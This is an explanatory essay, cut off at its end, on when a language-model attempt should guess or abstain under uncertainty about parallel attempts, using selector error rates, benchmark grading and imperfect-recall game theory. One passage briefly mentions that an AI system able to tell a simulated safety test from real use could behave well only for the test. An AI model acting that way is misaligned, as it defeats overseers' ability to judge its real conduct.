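# Whether an AI attempt should guess or abstain when it cannot tell if other attempts are running in parallel

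## What a single attempt knows, and why the number of attempts matters

When a large language model is unsure about a question, it can guess by submitting its best answer, or abstain by saying it does not know. Which is better depends on what happens to the answer afterwards. Sometimes a user asks once and receives whatever the model writes. At other times, the software around the model asks it the same question many times in parallel, keeps the best answer and discards the rest. A wrong guess can do real damage if it goes straight to a user, but almost none if a better answer replaces it. The model may receive the same prompt in both cases. No single paper seems to pose the problem in this form. Parts of an answer come from machine learning and from decision theory, where philosophers and game theorists have long studied agents who do not know which situation they are in.

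An *attempt* is one execution of the model on one question, without access to any other execution. A *run* is one occasion on which someone puts a question to the model. A *lone run* has a single attempt, whose answer goes to the user unchanged. A *batch* has several parallel attempts. A *selector*, such as a test suite, a proof checker, or a second model that scores answers, picks the best attempt, and only that one counts.

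Suppose half of a service's runs are lone runs and half are batches of ten. A user asks why a program crashes on certain files, and an attempt finds a plausible repair that it cannot test. Its *confidence*, the probability that its best answer is right, is 20%. A right answer is worth 1, abstaining is worth 0, and a wrong answer in a lone run is worth −1. These figures are illustrative.

In a lone run, guessing has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, so the attempt should abstain. For the batch, suppose for now that the ten attempts succeed or fail independently, and that the selector always spots a right answer and delivers nothing when there is none. If all ten guess, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so the run is worth about 0.89. If all ten abstain, it is worth 0. The attempts should therefore guess, even though each has the same prompt and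 the same 20% chance of being right as the lone attempt. A smaller batch can also favor guessing, since with four attempts the chance that at least one is right is still 59%.

### How one model produces many attempts

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software samples one, meaning it picks a token at random according to those probabilities. An early pick can change the reasoning in the rest of the answer, so ten runs of the same model on the same prompt may produce ten different answers. In *best-of-n*, engineers generate n answers and keep one.

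Each attempt works in its own context window, which is the text the model can take into account as it writes. The window holds the prompt and the attempt's own work so far. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes this kind of separation for Codex, the company's coding agent. A task in the cloud runs in an isolated environment with its own copy of the user's code, and all the information in a session has to fit within the model's context window. Parallel attempts share the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and therefore its habits and general knowledge, but they share no memory of the current task. The selector runs only after they have finished, so its choice can't help any of them decide whether to guess or abstain.

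Codex also offers the clearest current example of a batch. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, the documentation for the command-line version, shows how to send a cloud task with the prompt "Summarize open bugs". It then shows the same command with `--attempts 3`, which requests three solutions instead of one. (The setting accepts values from 1 to 4, so the running example uses more attempts than Codex allows.) Both commands use the same prompt. The number of attempts is a separate instruction to the service, and an attempt cannot read it unless the service passes it on.

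Users can choose the selector themselves. *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on an independent blog, gives a script that relies on integration tests, which automatically check that the parts of a program work together. The script saves an attempt that passes and stops with an error if none does, as the selector in the running example does. Vaughan also suggests queuing several tasks in the morning with two attempts each and choosing between the results later. In that case the selector is a person reading code, who is probably less reliable than the tests.

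Other products hide the parallel work behind a single reply. OpenAI's (2026) system card (a safety report) for GPT-5.5 describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model using parallel test-time compute, meaning extra computation that runs side by side while the model is answering. OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as good evidence about Pro, but it tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could change the risks. The newer GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models instead have a switch between standard and pro modes. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models says that pro mode does more work and aggregates it into the final answer, but it does not specify that the work runs in parallel.

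Google has a comparable mode for its Gemini models, Deep Think. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, credits its results to exploring several hypotheses in parallel. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* presents the February 2026 version as a mode on top of the ordinary Gemini 3.1 Pro. Deep Think fits the running example only loosely, much less closely than the separate attempts in Codex. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* explains that the model can revise or combine ideas on the way to an answer, so a bad idea might affect the result instead of being discarded.

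The extra work costs money and takes time, which helps explain why lone runs remain common. OpenAI bills pro mode's tokens at the model's standard rate and recommends the mode for difficult tasks that can tolerate a wait. Its guide to GPT-5.6 also suggests the mode when quality matters more than speed. If users ask for batches mainly when a question is hard, then an attempt that is only 20% confident has some evidence that it is in a batch. The half-and-half split in the running example should therefore describe runs on questions that leave the model about this unsure, not all of the service's traffic.

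### Not knowing which attempt one is

Suppose an attempt could read a complete log of what the service did that day. At 10:04 the service started a batch of ten attempts at the question about the crashing program. At 10:07 another user sent the same question, word for word, and the service ran it once. The log lists all eleven attempts by starting time, but an attempt with no clock cannot tell which entry is its own, so it does not know whether its answer will go straight to a user.

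Philosophers call this *indexical* (or self-locating) uncertainty, after words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who says them, where and when. It is uncertainty about who, where or when one is, or in this case which attempt one is. Someone can know every fact about the world and still have this uncertainty, just as a walker with a perfect map of a city can have no idea where on it she is.

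In the running example, an attempt's uncertainty about whether it is alone can be ordinary uncertainty, which more facts about the world would resolve. Suppose the service handles only one run in its whole existence, and a coin toss decides whether that run is a lone attempt or a batch. The attempt doesn't know how the coin fell, and a full description of the world would settle whether it is alone. But if the service handles thousands of runs, the world contains many lone attempts and many batch attempts. The full description no longer helps, because the attempt still can't tell which of them it is.

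The probability that an attempt is alone depends on whether we count runs or attempts. In the example, half of the runs are lone runs, but each of the others is a batch of ten attempts, so only one attempt in eleven is alone. Philosophers have argued since at least 2000 over which kind of count should guide belief, mostly through a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty.

### Many copies as one forgetful agent

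Game theory's standard way to describe a decision problem is as a tree. At each branching point, either the agent chooses an action or a chance event occurs. An *information set* is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the player always knows the structure of the whole tree, as the walker knows the map, and lacks only the knowledge of which point in the set it has reached.

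Every point in an information set must offer the same actions, and a strategy must give each action the same probability at every point. An attempt therefore cannot follow the rule "guess in a batch, abstain in a lone run." It must use a single *guess rate*, the probability of submitting an answer instead of abstaining, in both kinds of run.

An agent with *perfect recall* never forgets what it has seen or done. Formally, for any two points in the same information set, the agent must have passed through the same information sets and taken the same actions, in the same order, to reach them. Otherwise, the agent has lost information it once had, and it has *imperfect recall*. *Absentmindedness* is the special case in which a single path through the tree enters the same information set more than once, so the agent cannot tell whether it has been there before. The standard example is a driver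 who cannot remember whether they have already passed an earlier exit.

The running example fits this scheme. Chance moves first and picks a lone run or a batch with equal probability. The lone branch has one decision point, while the batch branch has ten decisions in sequence. The attempts actually run side by side, but since none of them sees what another has done, the tree can put them in any order without changing the problem. Each decision on the batch branch splits every path in two, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 decision points. With the lone one there are 1,024, all in one information set because the prompt is the same at every point. Any path down the batch branch enters that set ten times. On the second visit the agent has already guessed or abstained once and doesn't know it. Tewolde and colleagues measure the degree of absentmindedness by the largest number of such visits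 on one path, which is ten here.

An attempt never knew what the others were doing, so it has not literally forgotten anything. Forgetting appears only if we treat the ten attempts as ten moments in the life of a single agent, so that anything one copy knew and another does not counts as lost. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, defend this treatment for AI in particular. Users may run the same source code in many places at once, and it can still be useful to regard all the copies as one agent whose parts hold different information. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, similarly describe a team whose members want the same thing but cannot communicate as a single "meta-player". Parallel attempts qualify as such a team as long as what matters is the run's output, not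 which attempt gets the credit.

Ten colleagues can agree beforehand that five of them will guess and five will abstain, because each knows her own name. Ten copies with identical prompts have no names to divide the roles by, so any fixed rule makes all ten act alike, and they can differ only by chance. The 2023 paper gives the example of a recommendation system that runs on many phones, out of contact with its makers for a day, while the makers want to learn what people like. A fixed rule would show every user the same content and teach the makers very little, so the system does better to randomise on each phone. A single agent with perfect recall and no opponents never strictly needs to randomise, but an agent spread over copies sometimes does, which is why the guess rate can take any value from 0 to 1.

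However, independent randomising coordinates choices poorly. The 2024 paper describes a forgetful footballer who chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, without remembering the first choice, and who can score only if the two match. If the player tosses a fresh coin for each choice, the two will differ half the time. Using one toss for both would solve the problem, but the player would have to remember the result. Parallel attempts are in a similar position. Because each makes its own random draws, they cannot ensure that exactly three of the ten guess.

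The tree assumes that the agent knows exactly how often runs of each kind occur. A real language model has only its training and the prompt as evidence about its deployment, and either could mislead it. If the prompt revealed the setting, the information set would split in two and most of the difficulty would disappear. Sometimes people have good reason to withhold that information. The 2026 paper discusses safety tests in simulated environments, which are informative only if the AI system cannot distinguish them from the real world, since otherwise it could behave well just for the test. With parallel attempts, the information seems to be missing by accident, because of how services pass prompts along.

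### The tasks in order

The decision whether to guess breaks down into six tasks.

1. Fix the payoffs. The example assumed a faultless selector, and real ones sometimes let a wrong answer through.
2. Find the best common policy. Before any attempt starts, someone outside the system can look for the guess rate with the highest average payoff per run. Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023 that problems of this type can be computationally intractable, but here there is only one number to choose.
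3. Form a credence, a degree of belief. An attempt that has just read its prompt needs some probability that it is alone, and counting runs gives a different figure from counting attempts.
4. Pair the credence with a decision rule. An attempt can hold the behaviour of the others fixed while it weighs its own choice, or it can assume that they will all choose as it does. A belief that works well with one of these assumptions can give bad advice with the other.
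5. Allow for shared errors. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and then the figure of 89% is too high.
6. Check what training has taught. A model may never calculate any of this before it answers, and the habits that it brings from training may amount to some other policy altogether.

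## Working out what a wrong answer costs in each kind of run

The attempt's confidence is p, and the *penalty* c is the amount lost by delivering a wrong answer when a right one is worth 1. In the running example c = 1, but elsewhere it might be much larger, or zero.

### The threshold for a lone answer

A guess in a lone run gains 1 with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p, so its expected payoff is p − (1 − p)c. That is at least as good as abstaining when

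p ≥ c/(1 + c).

With no penalty (c = 0), the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. With c = 1 it is 50%, and with c = 3 it is 75%. At 20%, the attempt at the crashing program is well below the 50% it needs. If it is running alone, it should guess only if the penalty for a wrong repair is at most a quarter of the gain from a right one. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that look up documents before answering, sets the penalty at 4, so a system should answer only when it is at least 80% confident.

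The rule, which engineers call Chow's reject rule, is older than language models. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) credit Chow with formalizing the tradeoff between errors and rejections. Their own scoring is equivalent to the same rule. For a threshold τ, a right answer earns 1 − τ and a wrong one loses τ. Dividing both by 1 − τ gives a reward of 1 and a penalty of τ/(1 − τ).

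The rule needs an accurate p, which models are not always good at estimating. Terven and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-14B, an open model, on short factual questions at thresholds of 65% and 85%. Their baseline asked the model whether its own answer was true, then corrected the resulting score using 500 other questions with known answers. They also trained a separate checker on 8,000 of the model's answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the checker raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set, NQ-Open, the checker still scored worse than a system that never answers. The running example generously assumes that the attempt's 20% is accurate.

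### Graders that charge nothing for errors

Most tests that developers use to compare models set c to zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call this binary grading, where a right answer scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. They prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the model believes about the right answer, because an abstention always scores 0 while at least one possible answer has some chance of scoring 1.

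Two imaginary models illustrate the effect. Model A admits when it is unsure and never invents an answer. Model B is similar but always guesses when unsure. B scores higher but gives its users more false answers.

Kalai and colleagues then looked at how ten popular benchmarks (standard test sets) score "I don't know", and found that nine give it no credit. One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and its patch is checked with unit tests, so the attempt at the crashing program would either pass or fail. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades each response from 1 to 10. Even there, an honest "I don't know" may score below a fair answer with invented details.

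*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reported that none of four dominant benchmarks rewards abstaining. It adds that even a random guess has a positive expected score on a multiple-choice test, so guessing beats abstaining however little the model knows, while on an open question the model needs at least some clue before a guess is worth anything. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of accuracy as a headline measure in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in *Nature*. Invented answers are still not inevitable because, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out, a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

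The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is the lone-run rule in reverse. The test picks a confidence threshold t, states it in the prompt, and charges t/(1 − t) for an error. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and one of 90% gives a penalty of 9. (For 75% the 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

### Why a guess is safe behind a perfect selector

In a batch of ten with the perfect selector assumed earlier, the effect of one attempt's guess depends on what the other nine submit. If one of them is right, the user gets a right answer whatever the tenth does. If none is right, a correct guess by the tenth raises the payoff from 0 to 1, and a wrong guess leaves it at 0. Guessing can therefore only help, at any confidence above zero and for any penalty.

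How much a guess helps depends on what the other attempts do. If the other nine abstain, a guess adds 0.2 to the expected payoff. If all nine guess and errors are independent, they all fail only 13% of the time, so the tenth guess adds 0.027.

The safety of guessing also depends on whether the selector can withhold every answer. Some systems always deliver the highest-scoring answer, however low the score. Even if such a system ranked every right answer above every wrong one, all ten guesses would be wrong 11% of the time, and the user would then receive a wrong answer. This lowers the expected payoff of ten guesses from 0.89 to about 0.79. If the other nine attempts abstain, the one remaining guess goes straight to the user, and its expected payoff is −0.6, the same as in a lone run.

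Binary grading and a perfect selector both make guessing the best choice, but for unrelated reasons. Under binary grading, a wrong answer counts as the model's final answer but scores no lower than an abstention. In a parallel batch, a wrong answer would be just as harmful as usual if it reached the user, but the selector discards it.

If the penalty for a wrong repair rises from 1 to 100, a lone attempt has to be 99% confident before it answers, while the batch with a perfect selector is still worth 0.89. A benchmark that starts subtracting points for errors removes the first reason to guess but not the second.

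Some benchmarks mix the two kinds of run. A common measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. It doesn't penalize wrong answers, and it assumes that somebody can pick out the right one. A model that does well on pass@k might still guess badly in a lone run.

### Selectors that let wrong answers through

"Failure is free" holds only for a selector that never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose instead that it accepts wrong answers at a rate f, and still accepts all the right ones. If only one attempt guesses, the user gets a right answer with probability p and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. The guess pays only while

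p > (1 − p)fc.

This is the lone-run rule with the penalty reduced from c to fc. In a lone run, every wrong answer gets through, so f = 1.

The same condition decides whether a whole batch should guess. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact success rate for a selector that delivers one of the accepted answers at random. Let s = p + (1 − p)f, the chance that the selector accepts any given guess. If all n attempts guess, it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, and the answer that it delivers is then right with probability p/s. Iyengar's formula multiplies the two. It counts only right answers, but charging c for each wrong delivery is a small extension, and the expected payoff becomes

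[1 − (1 − s)ⁿ] × [p − (1 − p)fc]/s.

In the running example with f = 0.1, the selector accepts 28% of guesses. It accepts at least one of the ten 96% of the time. When it does, the delivered answer is right 71% of the time and wrong 29%. The batch payoff is 0.41, less than half of the original 0.89. At f = 0.25, accepted answers are as likely to be wrong as right, so the payoff is zero.

The batch size n appears only in the first bracket, which is never negative, so more attempts can make a gain or a loss bigger but can't turn a loss into a gain. With f = 0.1, a single checked guess is worth 0.12 and ten are worth 0.41. A selector with f above 0.25 would make guessing a net loss at any batch size.

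Real selectors fall on both sides of that line. Iyengar measured how often the tests in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, accept programs that a more thorough set of tests rejects. The rate ranged from 1.5% for programs by Vicuna-7B, a small, old model, to 31% for programs by GPT-4o. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, language models acting as judges accepted 51% of wrong answers. The table applies these rates to the running example. Its thresholds and payoffs are calculated with c = 1 and assume that the selector accepts every right answer.

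| Selector | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Confidence needed to guess | Payoff if all ten guess at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | Above 0% | 0.89 |
| HumanEval tests, Vicuna-7B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.80 |
| Illustrative | 10% | 9% | 0.41 |
| Illustrative | 25% | 20% | 0 |
| HumanEval tests, GPT-4o | 31% | 24% | −0.11 |
| Language-model judge, MATH-500 | 51% | 34% | −0.34 |
| None | 100% | 50% | −0.60 |

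The measured rates are averages over many tasks, and the rate could be quite different on questions where a model is only 20% confident. Still, abstaining may be the better choice in a batch checked by an ordinary test suite or a language-model judge, just as it is in a lone run.

It may seem odd that the stronger model's mistakes get through more often. Iyengar found the same pattern across 17 models on HumanEval: the more accurate the model, the more of its wrong programs passed the tests. This does not make strong models worse to use. A model that is right 90% of the time with f = 31% has few wrong programs to begin with, and only about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. A model that is right 10% of the time with f = 5% ends up with 31% wrong among those accepted. (The second pair of numbers is invented for comparison.)

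In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the share of wrong programs among those that pass the tests and found it higher for weaker models. Some weak models could not match the accuracy of a single answer from GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their passing programs were wrong.

### What happens as the batch grows

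Stroebl and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to the batch in the running example. They generated 200 programs for each HumanEval task and delivered the first one that passed the original tests. A delivered program earned 1 point if it was actually correct and incurred a penalty of between 0 and 8 points if it was wrong. Finding no passing program scored 0. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was zero, so the model should not try at all. These results assume that computing costs nothing.

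This result differs from the formula above, in which more attempts never turn a gain into a loss, because the formula describes one question with a fixed p and the experiment averages over easy and hard tasks. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts. Further attempts then matter only on the hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. The speed of the decline varied a lot between models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

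In a batch, an attempt's guess therefore matters most when the other attempts have produced nothing acceptable, which suggests that the question is hard. If the attempt got its 20% by averaging over easy and hard questions, that figure will be too high in that case.

Mathematics has both the best selectors and some poor ones. Stroebl and colleagues treat a proof checker as an oracle, because any proof it accepts is certain to be correct. A batch of formal proofs therefore belongs in the top row of the table, but ordinary written solutions do not. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic and manual grading and found that automatic grading overstated accuracy at every sample count tested. The overstatement was larger on harder benchmarks, where a model has more reason to be unsure.

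Asking more judges does not always help. When Iyengar replaced one judge on MATH-500 with a majority vote of nine calls, the acceptance of wrong answers rose from 51% to 53%. A third of the wrong answers had fooled at least six of the eight judges in the pool, so asking again mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls raised success with 64 attempts by 4.8 percentage points.

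Selectors also reject some right answers. This matters more when there is only one attempt, because in a batch another right answer may get through. In one of Iyengar's tests, an agent fixed 32.5% of software issues in a single attempt. Passing its patches through a language-model checker cut that to 25.1%. But the test did not penalize wrong patches, and a high enough penalty could justify the checker even for a single attempt.

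Many selectors give each answer a score instead of a yes or no. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the model's accuracy and the selector's ROC curve determine how well such a selector performs on a given question. The curve gives the shares of right and wrong answers that the selector accepts at each cutoff. With a perfect selector, the paper's formula reduces to the familiar 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

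With an imperfect selector, accuracy usually levels off below 100% as attempts increase, at a limit set by the strictest cutoffs. If right answers pass those cutoffs L times as often as wrong ones, accuracy approaches Lp/(Lp + 1 − p). In the running example, L = 4 gives a limit of 50%, which just breaks even when c = 1.

Dorner and colleagues also warn against judging a selector by small batches of attempts. On one school mathematics question, selectors built on different models performed almost identically with up to three attempts, but their performance differed widely with more. A developer who gets good results with three attempts could therefore get unexpected results with ten.

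Other experiments show that the limit can persist even with many answers to choose from. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) describes a question that a model answered correctly 30% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers raised the success rate, but it stayed below 80%. On about 175 of 500 problems, the highest-scoring of 64 answers was correct between 10% and 90% of the time.

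Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove in *Best-of-Majority* that an imperfect score can make best-of-n less accurate as n grows, because each extra answer is another chance to find a wrong one that the scorer overrates. Dorner and colleagues show that, when answers are simply right or wrong, this can happen only if a higher score sometimes goes with a lower chance of being right.

### Why a wrong guess costs something in a majority vote

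Majority voting doesn't require checking whether any answer is correct. The software counts the answers and returns the most common one. This works much better for questions with short answers, such as a number, than for fixing the crashing program, because two working repairs rarely match line by line.

A wrong guess can make the wrong answer win a vote. Suppose three of the other nine attempts give the right number, three give the same wrong number, and three abstain. If the tenth attempt repeats the wrong number, the wrong answer wins. If it abstains, there is a tie. A perfect selector would ignore the wrong guess.

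Whether a 20% guess is useful here depends on how the other 80% is divided among wrong answers. If it is spread over many, none with more than a 5% chance, then the right answer is the most common one and a large vote will almost always select it. Rakhsha and colleagues give this as the reason voting works on difficult problems at all. But if one tempting wrong answer has a 30% chance, it will win almost every large vote, and with c = 1 the payoff approaches −1. To decide whether to guess, an attempt therefore needs some idea of which wrong answers the other attempts are likely to give, as well as p and c.

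Di and colleagues prove that extra votes do not always help. They construct cases in which several wrong answers are each more likely than the right one, and voting keeps failing however many samples are drawn. Even weighting the votes by perfectly accurate scores does not always fix this. Iyengar reports that, on a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually produced at least one right answer for 98% of them, but the accuracy of majority voting stayed near 43%.

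### Compute and reviewers' time

An attempt has already used most of its compute by the time it decides whether to submit, so abstaining saves little. Checking the answer can add a lot more. Iyengar counts a call to a language-model judge as using the same compute as generating an answer, and running tests as using none. By that count, ten guesses with one judge call each use twice as much compute as the ten attempts alone.

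A service can save some of this by running attempts one after another and stopping at the first accepted answer. On programming contest problems, Iyengar found that stopping early used 5–25% less of the budget with about the same success. Running all ten attempts in parallel saves less, because the others are already under way when the first answer is accepted.

Reviewers' time can matter more. In the setup Vaughan suggests, a developer reads the results later and picks one. Suppose a right repair saves the developer an hour and reading each candidate takes six minutes, or 0.1 on the payoff scale. Reading all ten takes an hour, or 1.0, which is more than the 0.89 they are worth even if the developer never misjudges a repair. The net payoff is highest, at 0.19, when the developer reads four candidates in full.

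If the developer instead stops at the first right repair, the expected number of candidates read falls to about 4.5, and the value of the batch of ten, after subtracting reading time, rises to about 0.45. Each further candidate is then worth reading as long as its chance of being right exceeds the value of the time spent reading it. At six minutes per candidate, a 20% guess passes that test. A 5% guess would waste the developer's time, so the attempt should abstain even though the selector would never accept its mistake.

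## Finding the best common policy from outside

Game theorists call a policy *ex ante optimal* if it has the highest expected payoff, calculated before any attempt starts. A developer can find this policy by counting runs, without first deciding what an attempt should believe about its own situation.

### The payoff of a guess rate

Let g be the guess rate and q the share of lone runs, as a fraction of all runs. In a lone run, the attempt guesses with probability g, and each guess is worth p − (1 − p)c on average. In a batch of n, an attempt submits a right answer with probability gp, because it has to guess and the guess has to be right. The chance that none of the n attempts does so is (1 − gp)ⁿ. Otherwise, the perfect selector delivers a right answer. Weighting the two kinds of run by how common they are gives the expected payoff per run:

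U(g) = q g [p − (1 − p)c] + (1 − q)[1 − (1 − gp)ⁿ].

The last bracket assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently, which is too optimistic for copies of one model. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) predicts how often language models succeed over repeated samples. It uses the same kind of formula for samples that are independent given the question, then lets the success probability vary between questions.

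In the running example, the formula becomes

U(g) = −0.3g + 0.5[1 − (1 − 0.2g)¹⁰].

The first term falls at a constant rate, while the second rises quickly and then flattens. Raising the guess rate from 0 to 0.1 loses 0.03 in lone runs and gains about 0.09 in batches. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 loses another 0.03 but gains only 0.015. The best rate therefore lies between 0 and 1.

### Always guess, never guess, or toss a coin

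The slope of the payoff curve is

U′(g) = q[p − (1 − p)c] + (1 − q)np(1 − gp)ⁿ⁻¹,

and the slope itself changes at the rate

U″(g) = −(1 − q)n(n − 1)p²(1 − gp)ⁿ⁻².

This second expression is never positive, so the curve is *concave*, meaning it never bends upward. It therefore can't have two peaks with a dip between them, and the slopes at the two ends show where the best guess rate lies. The expected loss from a guess in a lone run is L = (1 − p)c − p.

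- **Always guess** if the curve is still rising, or just level, at g = 1. This happens when qL ≤ (1 − q)np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.
- **Never guess** if the curve is already falling, or just level, at g = 0. This happens when qL ≥ (1 − q)np.
- **Guess with a fixed probability** in all other cases. The best g is the one that makes the slope zero, so (1 − gp)ⁿ⁻¹ = qL / [(1 − q)np].

An attempt that is confident enough to guess in a lone run has an L of zero or less, so it should always guess.

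In the running example, L is 0.6 and the right-hand side of the last equation is 0.3. The ninth root of 0.3 is about 0.875, so 1 − 0.2g = 0.875 and g is about 0.63. Guessing at this rate yields 0.181 per run, compared with 0.146 for always guessing and 0 for never guessing.

At the best rate, an average of 6.3 of the ten attempts in a batch guess. The batch's chance of success falls from 89% to 74%, but so does the expected loss in a lone run, from 0.60 to 0.38. The developer doesn't need to find the exact rate, since any rate g from 0.5 to 0.8 yields at least 0.17.

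### Why separate coin tosses help

A fixed rule gives a payoff of either 0 or 0.146 here. If the developer tosses one coin each morning and has every attempt guess that day when it lands heads, the expected payoff is an average of 0 and 0.146, so it can't exceed 0.146. But if each attempt makes its own random choice, the payoff can reach 0.181.

Attempts do better when each chooses separately, because one batch can then contain both guesses and abstentions. At a guess rate of 0.63, all ten attempts abstain in about one batch in 19,000, while a lone attempt abstains 37% of the time. Lone attempts therefore avoid more than a third of their expected loss, and almost every batch still has guesses for the selector to check.

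Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, show that randomizing of this kind can help only when there is absentmindedness. Without it, each path includes at most one decision from any information set, so the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities of the actions there. Moving all the probability to the best action therefore loses nothing, and repeating this at every set produces a fixed strategy at least as good as the random one.

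This covers every agent with perfect recall, and some forgetful ones. If the agent is absentminded, one can always choose payoffs that make randomizing strictly better. Some path requires the agent to act differently on two visits to the same information set. If the payoff is 1 at the end of that path and 0 everywhere else, no fixed strategy can reach the 1, but a random one sometimes will. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) gives the smallest example, with payoff x(1 − x), where x is the probability of one of two actions. Taking either action with certainty gives 0, while choosing by a fair coin flip gives 1/4.

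Randomizing helps absentminded attempts only for some payoffs. If a service ran only batches, its attempts would be just as absentminded, but with a perfect selector they should all guess. The coin toss helps in the running example because some runs are lone runs, where a guess loses money on average.

Piccione and Rubinstein credit the result to Isbell, who published it in 1957. Isbell pictured the forgetful agent as an organization of many members with the same interests, which is much like a team of parallel attempts.

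### The absent-minded driver

The forgetful driver, the standard example of absentmindedness, also comes from Piccione and Rubinstein. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The second exit from the highway leads home, which is worth 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he can spend the night at a motel, worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he can't tell which of the two it is.

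If his rule is to exit, he always takes the first exit and gets 0. If his rule is to continue, he ends up at the motel and gets 1. No fixed rule ever takes him home. Suppose instead that he continues with probability x at each intersection. He reaches the motel with probability x² and home with probability x(1 − x), so his expected payoff is

x² + 4x(1 − x) = 4x − 3x².

The slope, 4 − 6x, is zero at x = 2/3. Continuing with that probability earns him 4/3 on average. A fair coin would earn him 1.25, again close to the best possible.

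The driver needs to continue first and then exit on the same journey. A batch never needs an abstention, so lone runs provide the only reason to abstain. The mathematics is otherwise similar. One probability governs several decisions on the same path, so the expected payoff is not linear in that probability and can be highest at a value between 0 and 1.

Philosophers and economists remember the driver mainly for a puzzle that arises once he is on the road. Suppose he can't randomize and has planned to continue. He reaches an intersection and thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth half of 4, or 2, which is better than the 1 he expects from his plan. Yet his preferences haven't changed, and he has learned nothing new, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection.

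Letting the driver randomize doesn't remove the conflict. If he weights each intersection by how often he reaches it, and assumes any change he makes will also apply later in the journey, the only policy he would never want to change is exiting with probability 5/9. The expected payoff of this policy, calculated from the bar, is only about 1.19.

Piccione and Rubinstein replied to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). They found that several other approaches agreed with the plan made in the bar, which is to exit with probability 1/3. One of these treats the driver at each intersection as a separate agent who takes the other's behavior as given. Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view on how to resolve the paradox, although in their original paper they called commitment to the plan made in advance the obvious norm. A developer who sets the guess rate in advance can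 make that commitment on behalf of every attempt, so a payoff of 0.181 is the natural standard for the running example. A method that leads attempts to some other guess rate earns less, even if it looks reasonable from inside an attempt.

### What identical copies give up

Separate coin tosses coordinate choices poorly, as with the forgetful footballer, but the size of the loss depends on the problem. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes two identical self-driving taxis, which earn 2 if they serve different groups of passengers and 1 if they choose the same group. Their best common policy is for each to toss a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average. Assigning one taxi to each group would earn 2.

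In the running example, coordination would add little. Suppose each attempt in a batch has a different number from 1 to 10, and a lone attempt has one of these numbers at random. An attempt can't tell from its number which kind of run it is in, but the developer can use the numbers to assign roles. In the best plan, attempts with six of the ten numbers guess, which earns 0.189 per run, compared with 0.181 for the coin toss. The gain is small because ten tosses at a rate of 0.63 usually give a number of guesses fairly close to six.

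The driver loses more. Piccione and Rubinstein consider two agents who are equally likely to reach the first intersection. If one always exits and the other always continues, they earn 2 on average, compared with the driver's 4/3.

Emmons and colleagues prove that when any such team uses the best common policy, no member can raise the team's payoff by changing only its own behavior. At a guess rate of 0.63, for example, one attempt could switch to always guessing or never guessing without changing the average payoff. But when the best common policy involves randomizing, two or more members can usually do better by changing together in different directions. If one attempt raised its guess rate and another lowered its own by the same amount, the average loss from lone runs would stay the same and batches would succeed slightly more often.

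This need to randomize does not seem unusual. When Emmons and colleagues generated games with random payoffs for two to five players, the best common policy they found was a randomized one in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game. They also give an example in which randomizing isn't worth trying. Ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action a, slightly more if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, and nothing otherwise. If each robot chooses independently between b and c, even the best odds produce exactly one b only 39% of the time, so all ten should choose a.

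### Letting confidence replace the coin

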